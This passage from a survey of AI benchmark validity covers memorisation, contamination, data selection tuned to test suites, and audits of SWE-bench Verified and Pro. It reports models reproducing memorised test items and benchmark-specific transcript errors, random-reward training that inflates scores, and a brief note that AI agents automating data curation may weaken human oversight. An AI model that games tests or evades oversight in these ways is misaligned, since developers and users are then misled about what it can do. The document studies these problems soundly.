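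The researchers split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then on mention practices such as adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data. (Choosing that data by its effect on benchmark scores can also amount to practice.) They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing and C is the computing power used in pretraining. Below the threshold c, a model does no better than random guessing, and above it accuracy rises with log C at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate a newer model is than an older one trained with the same computing power.

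This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the practice, and some had risen from chance-level scores to well above chance.

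To test whether practice explained the newer models' lead, the researchers trained copies of the older models on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups then received further practice, that lead disappeared too.

The best evidence against contamination as the main cause comes from a change of format. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests of school science and everyday inference, but evaluators usually don't show the model the options as a list. They compute the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and take the most probable one. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, a lead about as large as MMLU's appeared. The questions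 were the same, so memory of them can't easily explain why the newer models led in only one format. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability of each answer, the newer models' lead on it disappeared too, so these models had become better at multiple choice without necessarily knowing more.

After equal practice, models trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the newer models' lead did not disappear just because every model had reached the ceiling. The finding applies only to models trained with equal computing power. Newer models may still be better overall because developers used more computing power to train them.

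The ranking of models barely changed in the ImageNet replications, but it changed considerably when models were given equal practice before testing. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places. A buyer who intends to train a base model further would therefore learn little from its raw score. In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) note that even benchmarks targeting similar skills rank the same models in contradictory ways, and recommend making equal practice a default part of testing.

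But the method is expensive and requires access to the models' weights and suitable practice material. If a developer has trained on a large private collection of such questions, outsiders may not be able to match that collection.

### Random rewards on MATH-500

In 2025, a dispute over Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models showed how a model's memory can mislead people about a training method. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had become a standard way to improve mathematical reasoning. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

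Several teams reported that this worked with hardly any correct answers to train on. Some rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and others rewarded it for being confident. They often reported large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and took these as evidence of better reasoning.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with rewards assigned at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Llama models got no such benefit from random rewards.

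Shao and colleagues argued that training can bring out useful habits from pretraining, not that random rewards teach mathematics. One such habit is writing Python code in the middle of a solution, even though nothing runs the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of the model's solutions containing code rose from about 65% to over 90% under random rewards, and accuracy rose with it.

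Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that models had memorised the problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems and answered 53.6% correctly, although the prompt contained only part of each question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the 100 problems and answered 2% correctly.

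The comparison with newer problems is needed because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem from AIME 2025, a contest held after both models came out, Qwen completed 5 of 30 exactly and Llama 3. Given 60%, neither completed any. A match on the last few words is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, but more than 270 long matches on MATH-500 are hard to explain unless the problems were in the training data.

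To see whether random rewards improve anything beyond recall, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have seen. Their program RandomCalculation strings together random numbers, fractions and powers into expressions of up to 20 steps. The answers often have long decimal parts, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be paid. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, they used

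r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586 and the model is off by a half, it earns about 0.75. If it's off by ten, it earns about 0.5.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each kind to measure progress. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

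### What was left of the 21 points

Part of the original gain came from a starting score that understated the model's ability, not from reasoning or memory. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions were put in the official chat format, which they had never been trained on. Comparison with the score without that format showed that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had criticised the baselines in several such papers, arguing that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt. Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, with no training.

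Shao and Wu largely agree on how a random reward can change a model in a consistent direction. The training algorithm, GRPO, limits how far an update can move the probability of each word, in Wu's example to within 20% of its old value. A word with a probability of 0.5 can move to between 0.4 and 0.6. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies. Under random rewards, the limits push a word's probability up when it falls below its range and down when it rises above it. The 0.85 word can therefore only be pushed up. Over many updates, the model writes more of whatever it was already likely to write.

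They disagree about what that was. Wu and colleagues say it was mainly memorised answers. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the earlier explanation, that the bias amplifies behaviour learned in pretraining, and still uses Qwen as its case study. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments with training problems that don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and says random rewards mainly change how spread out the model's choices are. Those experiments address the worry that the training problems were contaminated, but Wu's evidence was about the test.

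*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the effect to memory and traces it to particular layers of the model. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what is in dispute. The model could have got some of those questions right by fixing its answer format or reasoning better.

The evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500 is very strong, but the evidence that memory produced most of the 21 points is weaker. RandomCalculation is not only newer than MATH-500 but also contains pure arithmetic and uses a different reward. Competition problems written after the model's release would have made a closer comparison. Whichever explanation of the random rewards is right, the teams that treated one model family's gain on one old test as better reasoning had no good grounds for doing so.

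### Transcripts that contradict the sound

A researcher can delete the evidence for an answer from a speech recording and check whether the model still gives that answer. Speech-recognition benchmarks compare a model's transcript with a reference transcript. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference, so lower is better.

In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) ran four tests of this kind on 11 models from a public leaderboard. Most models showed signs of being optimised for the benchmark on at least one test, but the tests didn't all flag the same models. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) then examined 11 openly available models in more depth. Both papers come from Hume AI, a voice AI company, and share many authors, so the second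 isn't an independent confirmation of the first.

Lebryk and colleagues mostly used VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches in the European Parliament whose reference transcripts contain many errors. To find these errors, they compared the transcripts of four of the 11 models. Where all four agreed with each other against the reference, the researchers counted the reference as wrong. This produced 1,113 errors in 745 clips, and 93% of them also appeared in corrections by human annotators. (They scored each of the four models only on errors that the other three had found.)

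A model that transcribes what is in the audio should rarely reproduce these errors. The six models with the lowest word error rates, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18 to 30% of them. Every model with a word error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced 10% or less. Cohere's model reproduced the most, at 30%, and OpenAI's Whisper the fewest, at 2%. On errors that people had marked, every model's rate was higher (52% for Cohere's and 8% for Whisper), but the models ranked in nearly the same order.

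About 3% of the words in the reference transcripts are wrong. A model that reproduces 30% of these errors instead of 2% therefore has a word error rate roughly 0.8 points lower, which is about the gap between the best six models and the rest.

For a second test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced a number in a correct recording. For example, they silenced the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", so the remaining sound should not reveal it. Cohere's model still produced the exact number in 27% of the VoxPopuli cases, and in 36% of those where the surrounding words were little help. On LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook recordings, the best models recovered around 40%.

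Some numbers can be guessed from the sentence. To remove this effect, the researchers compared the probability a model gives to the missing words r when it hears the recording x with the probability when it hears only silence x₀:

λ = [log p(r | x) − log p(r | x₀)] / (number of characters in r).

They call this the audio lift. A positive lift doesn't prove memory, because the rest of the recording may contain real clues, so they also had synthetic voices read the same sentences. For Cohere's model, the lift was 1.52 with the original recordings, 1.26 with cloned voices of other speakers from the test and 0.54 with a generic voice. For a missing number of five characters, that makes the right answer about 130 times as likely with the original recording as with the generic voice. Whisper's lift was higher with the generic voice than with the original, which suggests that synthetic speech doesn't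 itself cause the fall.

A third test used words whose spelling can't be determined from the audio. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts use "Mr" and LibriSpeech's use "Mister". Six of the 11 models switched between the two to match the benchmark more often than expected by chance. Eight matched the reference spelling more often than expected by chance for pairs such as "anyone" and "any one", both of which occur within LibriSpeech.

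### What triggers the wrong transcript

These models can recognise the words that they leave out. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts routinely omit a speaker's opening "Thank you, Mr President". On full clips, the six high scorers transcribed the phrase at most 6% of the time. When Lebryk and colleagues cut the recording down to the opening, the same models transcribed it 67 to 100% of the time.

Adding sound can have a similar effect. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each clip cut the share of reference errors that Cohere's model reproduced from 30% to 6%, and the share that Nvidia's Canary reproduced from 23% to 5%. The share for IBM's Granite hardly changed.

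The researchers also compared the models' internal activity when a clip ended in benchmark audio and when it ended in other speech. They then removed the average difference from one layer of the model. In three of the models, this eliminated most of the reproduced errors. Those models became more accurate, with word error rates against corrected transcripts falling by 25 to 40%, but they scored worse on the benchmark because its reference transcripts were faulty.

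Lebryk and colleagues also used VoxPopuli's original procedure to collect parliamentary recordings from June 2026, after all the models had finished training. On the old recordings, the six high scorers reproduced an average of 22% of the reference errors, and the other five models 5%. On the new ones, the averages were 15% and 11%, so most of the difference between the groups was specific to the benchmark's own recordings. Microsoft's Phi-4 was an exception, with 19% on both, so it may have learned how parliamentary transcripts are usually edited.

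How the models learned to do this is less clear. In the commonly used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the high scorers reproduced a slightly smaller share of the errors for those speakers (22%) than for the rest (26%). A model could learn from VoxPopuli's official training recordings to drop the "thank you", which would be training on the task and wouldn't break any rule. That wouldn't explain how Cohere's model recovers silenced numbers, but memory of the test clips would, and training on other recordings of the same debates might. Lebryk and colleagues note that most of the high scorers were trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen's speech model, which reproduced 9% of the errors, was trained on 40 million. But they don't know enough about the training data to identify the cause.

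### What each kind of test can prove

Most of these methods either detect that a model has memorised a test item or measure how much this helped it, but not both.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the benchmark | Part of the score depends on the old items | Whether leaked items, repeated selection or harder new items caused the drop |
| Corrected answer key | Real differences between models near the old ceiling | Whether a model had seen the answers |
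| Equal practice for all models | A lead came from practice on the question type | Whether the practised skill is useful outside the test |
| Completing cut-off problems | The items were in the training data | How many points they added |
| Random rewards on new problems | An earlier gain doesn't carry over to these problems | What produced the earlier gain |
| Faulty references and silenced words | The model follows something other than the sound of those words | How it learned to do so |

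Failing to find memorisation is also weaker evidence than finding it. A model that can't complete a cut-off problem may still have seen a paraphrase of its solution, and one that doesn't reproduce faulty transcripts may have memorised correct ones. GSM1k, the fresh copy, comes closest to measuring skill directly, since Phi-2's correct answers on it can't have come from remembering those problems. But it tests only the skill of solving short arithmetic word problems with whole-number answers.

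## Choosing training data and recipes by a fixed set of tests

A benchmark can shape a model that has never seen its questions, because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data. Language models learn mostly from web pages, many of which are of little use. Developers have to choose which pages to keep, and a full training run costs too much to repeat for every option.

### The loop from scores to data

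The usual way to choose is to experiment on small models:

1. Make several candidate datasets, for example by filtering the same web pages in different ways.
2. Train a small model on each, keeping everything else the same.
3. Score the small models on a fixed suite of benchmarks.
4. Keep the dataset whose model scores best, and train a large model on it.
5. Start the next round of candidates from the winner.

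*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared data filters by training a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the text each filter picked. It judged the filters by their average rank across the benchmarks.

Repeatedly choosing training data and recipes by the same tests can cause adaptive overfitting. It can also create a lasting preference for one kind of text, and gains from that preference would hold up on new test items of the same type.

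Researchers now hand parts of this loop to AI agents. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) lists several such set-ups, including PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains a given model against a given benchmark. *ParetoRSI-Gym* itself makes agents work on several subjects at once and adds other benchmarks to check whether the gains carry over. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) lists weaker human oversight of training data as a risk, although the agents' logs record why they chose each dataset.

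### How often a small experiment picks the right dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), measured how often small models correctly predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. They call the share of pairs where it did "decision accuracy".

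Judged by average score on ten question-answering benchmarks, the better of two datasets for the large model was also the better one for models with 150 million parameters about 80% of the time. The smaller runs used about 2% of the large run's computing power. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the small models gave the wrong choice for about 60. Many of these pairs were probably so close that a wrong choice would do little harm. None of the eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several small sizes was more efficient than ranking the models at one size.

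Decision accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a test of school science, even very small models gave useful rankings. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, small models did barely better than guessing.

In a follow-up, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell such benchmarks apart. They defined

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score,

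taken over models trained with similar computing power, and

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few scores / their average,

taken from versions saved near the end of one training run. Suppose small models trained on different datasets score between 36% and 44%, with an average of 40%, and a single model's score varies by 0.8 points between its last saved versions. The signal is 0.2, the noise is 0.02 and the ratio is 10. If the models had all scored between 39% and 41%, the ratio would be only 2.5.

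The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't always help. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios, decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Faulty questions may be part of the reason, since half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

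Improvements were larger when the score was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, rather than the number of correct answers. This score shows progress even when a small model gets everything wrong. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the change raised the ratio from 2 to 42 and decision accuracy from 68% to 95%.

But their formula uses the same score for the small and large models, so the 95% apparently refers to predicting which large model assigns higher probability to the correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues tested the harder case, using small models' probabilities to predict how many problems the large models would solve. Decision accuracy was about 80% on two programming benchmarks but stayed near chance on two maths benchmarks.

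A good ratio also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful. A test that scored answers by their length would probably have an excellent one. Choosing tests by this ratio can therefore exclude abilities that are hard to measure. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on Ai2's later model, describes dropping BoolQ and taking CruxEval out of the coding average. CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's inputs and outputs, was too noisy, although the team considered it relevant and unique. A change in the data that damaged this ability would no longer lower the average.

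### Aiming the data at the tests

Researchers at Apple asked what happens when developers skip the trial and error and choose training text directly for its resemblance to benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes their method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR:

1. Take more than 14,000 examples from the benchmarks and 10 million web documents, and use a language model to turn each into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
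2. For each benchmark example, rank all the documents by similarity to it.
3. Score each document by the best rank it gets from any example.
4. Train a small, fast program to recognise the top 10% of documents, and run it on the whole collection.
5. Train the language model on the best-scoring tenth of the text.

BETR targeted ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. Its examples came from the benchmarks' training sets, except for one benchmark that had only a test set. It was compared with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter whose developers had chosen its examples of good text by testing candidates on benchmarks. Models trained on text chosen by BETR matched the scores of those trained on DCLM-Baseline's selection with 55% of the computing power on one web collection and 40% on another. They needed 21% of the computing power to match models trained on unfiltered text.

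Leaked test questions can't explain this. When the researchers targeted the test questions instead of the training examples, the average score rose only from 62.3 to 62.4.

The gain came with worse performance on other tasks. The researchers also collected 39 benchmarks that didn't overlap with the ten, and compared models with 7 billion parameters on them.

| How the training text was chosen | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
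|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model aimed at the ten benchmarks scored highest on them but third on the rest, and the same happened with the second web collection. Aiming at a single benchmark had more drastic effects. In shorter training runs, a model aimed at HellaSwag scored 61.5% on it but only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model aimed at MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU.

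The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law. The comparison isn't quite neutral, because DCLM's own developers put together the test suite that the 39 benchmarks came from. Part of DCLM-Baseline's lead on them may come from the same kind of selection, done by hand. Still, a team that looked only at the ten benchmarks would have chosen the model that did worse on the other 39.

### What "quality" means in a quality filter

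Developers usually call these programs quality filters, a name that suggests they find text that is better in general. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset, a language model graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to copy the grades. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its grade enough to pass such a filter.

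*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) confirms that quality filters reliably raise benchmark scores, but finds that training on text they rate highly doesn't help a model learn the remaining text faster, which one might expect better text to do. It concludes that such filters should be seen only as a way to match the data to the evaluations. If so, "quality" has come to mean "raises our scores", which would be a mild case of narrowed judgement if the people who build the filters have forgotten that the two are different.

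Educational filtering can also look good in a small experiment but hurt a larger model. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on RefinedWeb, a more general web collection, using tasks where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With 240 million parameters, the FineWeb-Edu model was 5.0 points more accurate, though it had also become overconfident when wrong. With 1 billion parameters, it was 4.4 points less accurate. A team that ran the loop at the smaller size would have picked the wrong dataset for these tasks. On science questions, the filter helped by 2.1 points at the smaller size and 2.5 at the larger.

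Choosing data by a fixed set of tests can also exclude data that improves something the tests don't measure. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, filtered French and English text for the quality of the language. Their models wrote more fluently and coherently but did poorly on benchmarks. They then deliberately mixed test sets into the last stage of training. The scores became competitive again, and the writing got worse, but tolerably so. They also warn that the usual filters can let through more leaked test items, presumably because a page of exam questions looks educational.

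Filtering by quality alone also makes the text more uniform. In *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025), datasets filtered this way gave strong results early in training but diminishing returns later. Short trial runs would therefore overstate how well these datasets work in longer training.

### Instructions outside the familiar 25

Benchmarks also guide the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences. It has only 25 types of instruction, all of which a short program can check, and developers often generate training examples from the same types.

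*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second test of this skill, IFBench, with 58 new types of instruction. Under one of them, a response must contain two statements for every question. Ai2's Tülu 3 8B, an assistant with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. A failure to generalise doesn't explain the whole gap, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult instructions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, also scored below 50 on IFBench.

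A smaller experiment avoids the problem of difficulty. The researchers trained models on the test's types of instruction but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of the test's 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range.

Pyatkin and colleagues then trained a nearly finished version of Tülu 3 by rewarding it for following instructions of the types in IFEval and of 29 other types that appear in neither test.

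| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B before the extra training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After training on instructions alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training with a second reward for good answers | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model learned some of the general skill, since its IFBench score rose by 19 points. But its score fell by 12 points on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of the answers. In one example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and added several demands about keywords and length. The model answered by printing the keywords in bold over and over. The second reward reversed most of the drop on AlpacaEval, but also most of the gain on IFBench.

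### Development tests and unseen tests

Tülu 3's developers had already found the IFEval problem because they had divided their tests in advance. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that, for each core skill, the team used development tests to make decisions and kept at least one other test unseen until the end. The team designed the unseen tests separately, with prompts closer to what real users write. Afterwards, it ran them on earlier versions of the model to see which decisions had helped only on the development tests.

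| Change to the 8B model | Development test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Adding synthetic "persona" data | IFEval: 53.6 to 72.8 | IFEval-OOD: 18.0 to 17.6 |
| Adding maths data | MATH: 23.5 to 31.5 | DeepMind Mathematics: 23.3 to 32.3 |
| Later training on preferences and rewards | MATH: 31.5 to 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 to 35.4 |

IFEval-OOD, a forerunner of IFBench, has 52 unfamiliar types of instruction. The persona data, which a language model wrote from the viewpoint of invented people, added 19 points on IFEval but none on the unseen IFEval-OOD. The maths data helped equally on both tests.

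The MATH benchmark often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas. Tülu 3 learned to use LaTeX and did so on the unseen maths test too, where it disrupted the reasoning and interfered with the program that extracts the answers. Formatting therefore explains part of the missing gain from the later training, although a user who wanted plain text would have had the same trouble.

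An unseen test can also show progress that a development test misses. Between the first training stage and the second, the 70-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score, already near the maximum, fell from 92.9 to 92.4, while its score on harder unseen programming tasks rose from 12.2 to 23.0.

Ai2 kept the practice for its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the development tests largely carried over to the held-out ones, and urges all developers to declare such a division. Olmo 3 has 43 development tasks and four held-out benchmarks. Its results partly support the earlier finding:

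| Base model | Development maths tests | Held-out DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 41.7 | 16.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 54.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 24.1 |

Olmo 3 improved on its predecessor both on the maths tests its developers had used during development and on DeepMind Mathematics, which they hadn't used. It led Meta's Llama by 18 points on the development tests but had no lead on DeepMind Mathematics. Its lead in programming did carry over. In maths, its training may have favoured the word problems and competition problems in the development set. Or Llama's developers may have used DeepMind Mathematics themselves, which outsiders can't check.

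The rule has weaknesses when one organisation chooses both the development and held-out tests. Ai2 had used its held-out tests before. MMLU-Pro and DeepMind Mathematics had been unseen tests for Tülu 3, so Ai2 had already studied and published how its models failed on them. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, moved from development in Tülu 3 to held-out in Olmo 3, while GSM8K was held out for OLMo 2 and used for development in Olmo 3. Outsiders have also started to copy Ai2's choice of tests. *OPEN-1B* (2026) evaluates its model on OLMo 2's development and held-out benchmarks.

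The larger weakness is that the same developers choose which abilities both the development tests and the held-out tests measure. Each of Olmo 3's held-out benchmarks matches an ability its developers were already targeting. Tülu 3's unseen tests covered knowledge, reasoning, maths, programming and following instructions, but not safety, which had only development tests. Its developers left long conversations, languages other than English and the use of tools for later work. A change in training could damage any of these last three abilities without lowering scores on either set of tests.

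### When targeting a benchmark builds ability

Every way of choosing data favours some uses over others, whether or not anyone states the target. The Apple researchers therefore argue for choosing the target openly and making it broad, and their results support this view. The model whose data was chosen for the 39 other benchmarks slightly beat DCLM-Baseline on the ten standard ones. In shorter training runs, the same method scored 60.9 on those ten, compared with 56.0 for unfiltered text. Going from one target benchmark to five did not improve scores on the ten, but adding more after that helped steadily.

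Tülu 3's maths data is another success, since it raised scores on an unseen test as much as on the test its developers tracked. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports that a more refined educational filter raised average scores on both general and educational tasks, although each comparison is based on a single training run.

The conflict between specialised and general ability may also ease as models grow. The Apple researchers found that the best share of text to keep rose from about 3% for a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to about 30% for one of 10²³. They fitted the curve

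F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25,

where F is the percentage to keep and C the number of operations. Taken literally, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, beyond which filtering would no longer help. That is hundreds of times larger than any run in the study, and the researchers warn that the curve may bend before then. They also didn't check whether the benefits of targeting survive later training.

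## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: two coding benchmarks dropped in 2026

A team that uses a test to choose data or models assumes that the test marks answers correctly. In 2026, OpenAI decided that two of the best-known AI coding tests marked answers too unreliably to measure the strongest models. In February it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July.

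### From a bug report to hidden tests

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Its makers collected resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each issue they also took the pull request that resolved it, meaning the change that a programmer proposed and the project accepted. A task then works like this:

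1. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It writes a patch, a set of changes to that code.
3. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has never seen. One group fails on the old code and should now pass. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
4. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

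Most tests in the first group come from the same pull request as the fix. Programmers wrote them to check that one fix, so they can reject other fixes that work, which made many of the original tasks unfair. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people reviewing each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them at launch. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

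### The February audit

By early 2026, scores were rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

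They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for something the issue didn't specify, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One faulty task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. A model that shows the types correctly but uses another name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

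OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. The three were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each model produced details it could only have learned in training, such as the exact lines of the original fix. The examples are convincing evidence that all three had seen parts of the benchmark, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores.

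### A practical ceiling near 84%

Of the 138 audited tasks, 59.4% is 82. If no system could solve any of these fairly, the practical ceiling of the whole benchmark would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

The best score was then less than three points below the ceiling. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue never explicitly asks for. A model can guess such a name, infer it from the surrounding code or remember it, but luck is unlikely to explain 31 such successes. In its written reasoning on the `edit_only` task, GPT-5.2 also recalled that the parameter appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework being repaired.

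Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose over the six months. They also make a score near the ceiling hard to interpret. A model that scored 80.9% without solving any of the 82 faulty tasks solved 97% of the sound ones. If it solved 31 faulty tasks, it solved 89% of the sound ones and still had plenty of room to improve.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked these tasks for being hard, and overly strict tests make a task harder. The other 362 tasks presumably have fewer such faults, but any they do have would further lower the highest achievable score. Picking tasks that a model fails also misses tests that are too weak, since a model can pass those with an incomplete fix.

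In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each task's issue and hidden tests, and asked whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail those tests. They flagged a task only if both models judged that one could, which was the case for 117 tasks (23%). On tasks classed as strict or fair on earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

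The 30 best public entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. These rates imply an average score of about 75%, including seven points from flagged tasks, whose tests check for more than the issue asks for. If nobody could pass a flagged task, the highest possible score would be 77%.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them but broken nothing else. This time, 61% passed. Counting these as correct would raise the score of each of the 30 entries by 7 to 12 percentage points. That's an upper limit, because looser tests also let some wrong patches through. When the researchers had tests loosened in a similar way for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

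Weak tests cause an error in the other direction that may be even larger. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a study that strengthened the tests and rejected about 20% of the top entries' previously passing patches, which is 15 points on an average score of 75%. The two errors partly cancel in the average score, but not in the ranking. Loosening the strict tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30 entries, and strengthening the weak ones changed the rank of all 30. ImageNet's ranking, by contrast, barely changed when researchers tested the same models on new photographs.

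### The move to Pro

The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in 2025. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists contamination, a narrow range of tasks and oversimplified problems among the weaknesses the benchmark was meant to address. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task includes a human-written description, with a list of requirements that is supposed to show the model what the tests will check.

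OpenAI recommended Pro on the basis of evidence about contamination. When it questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the audit of Verified had also found unfair tests, and this evidence gave no reason to think that Pro's tests were any fairer.

A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged readers not to switch to Pro. Its author had used Claude to audit 100 random tasks. The tests were often so lenient that they barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. One set of tests, from a project called flipt, required a wrong answer. A bug in flipt had made the condition "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and Pro had copied the tests from before the programmers fixed it.

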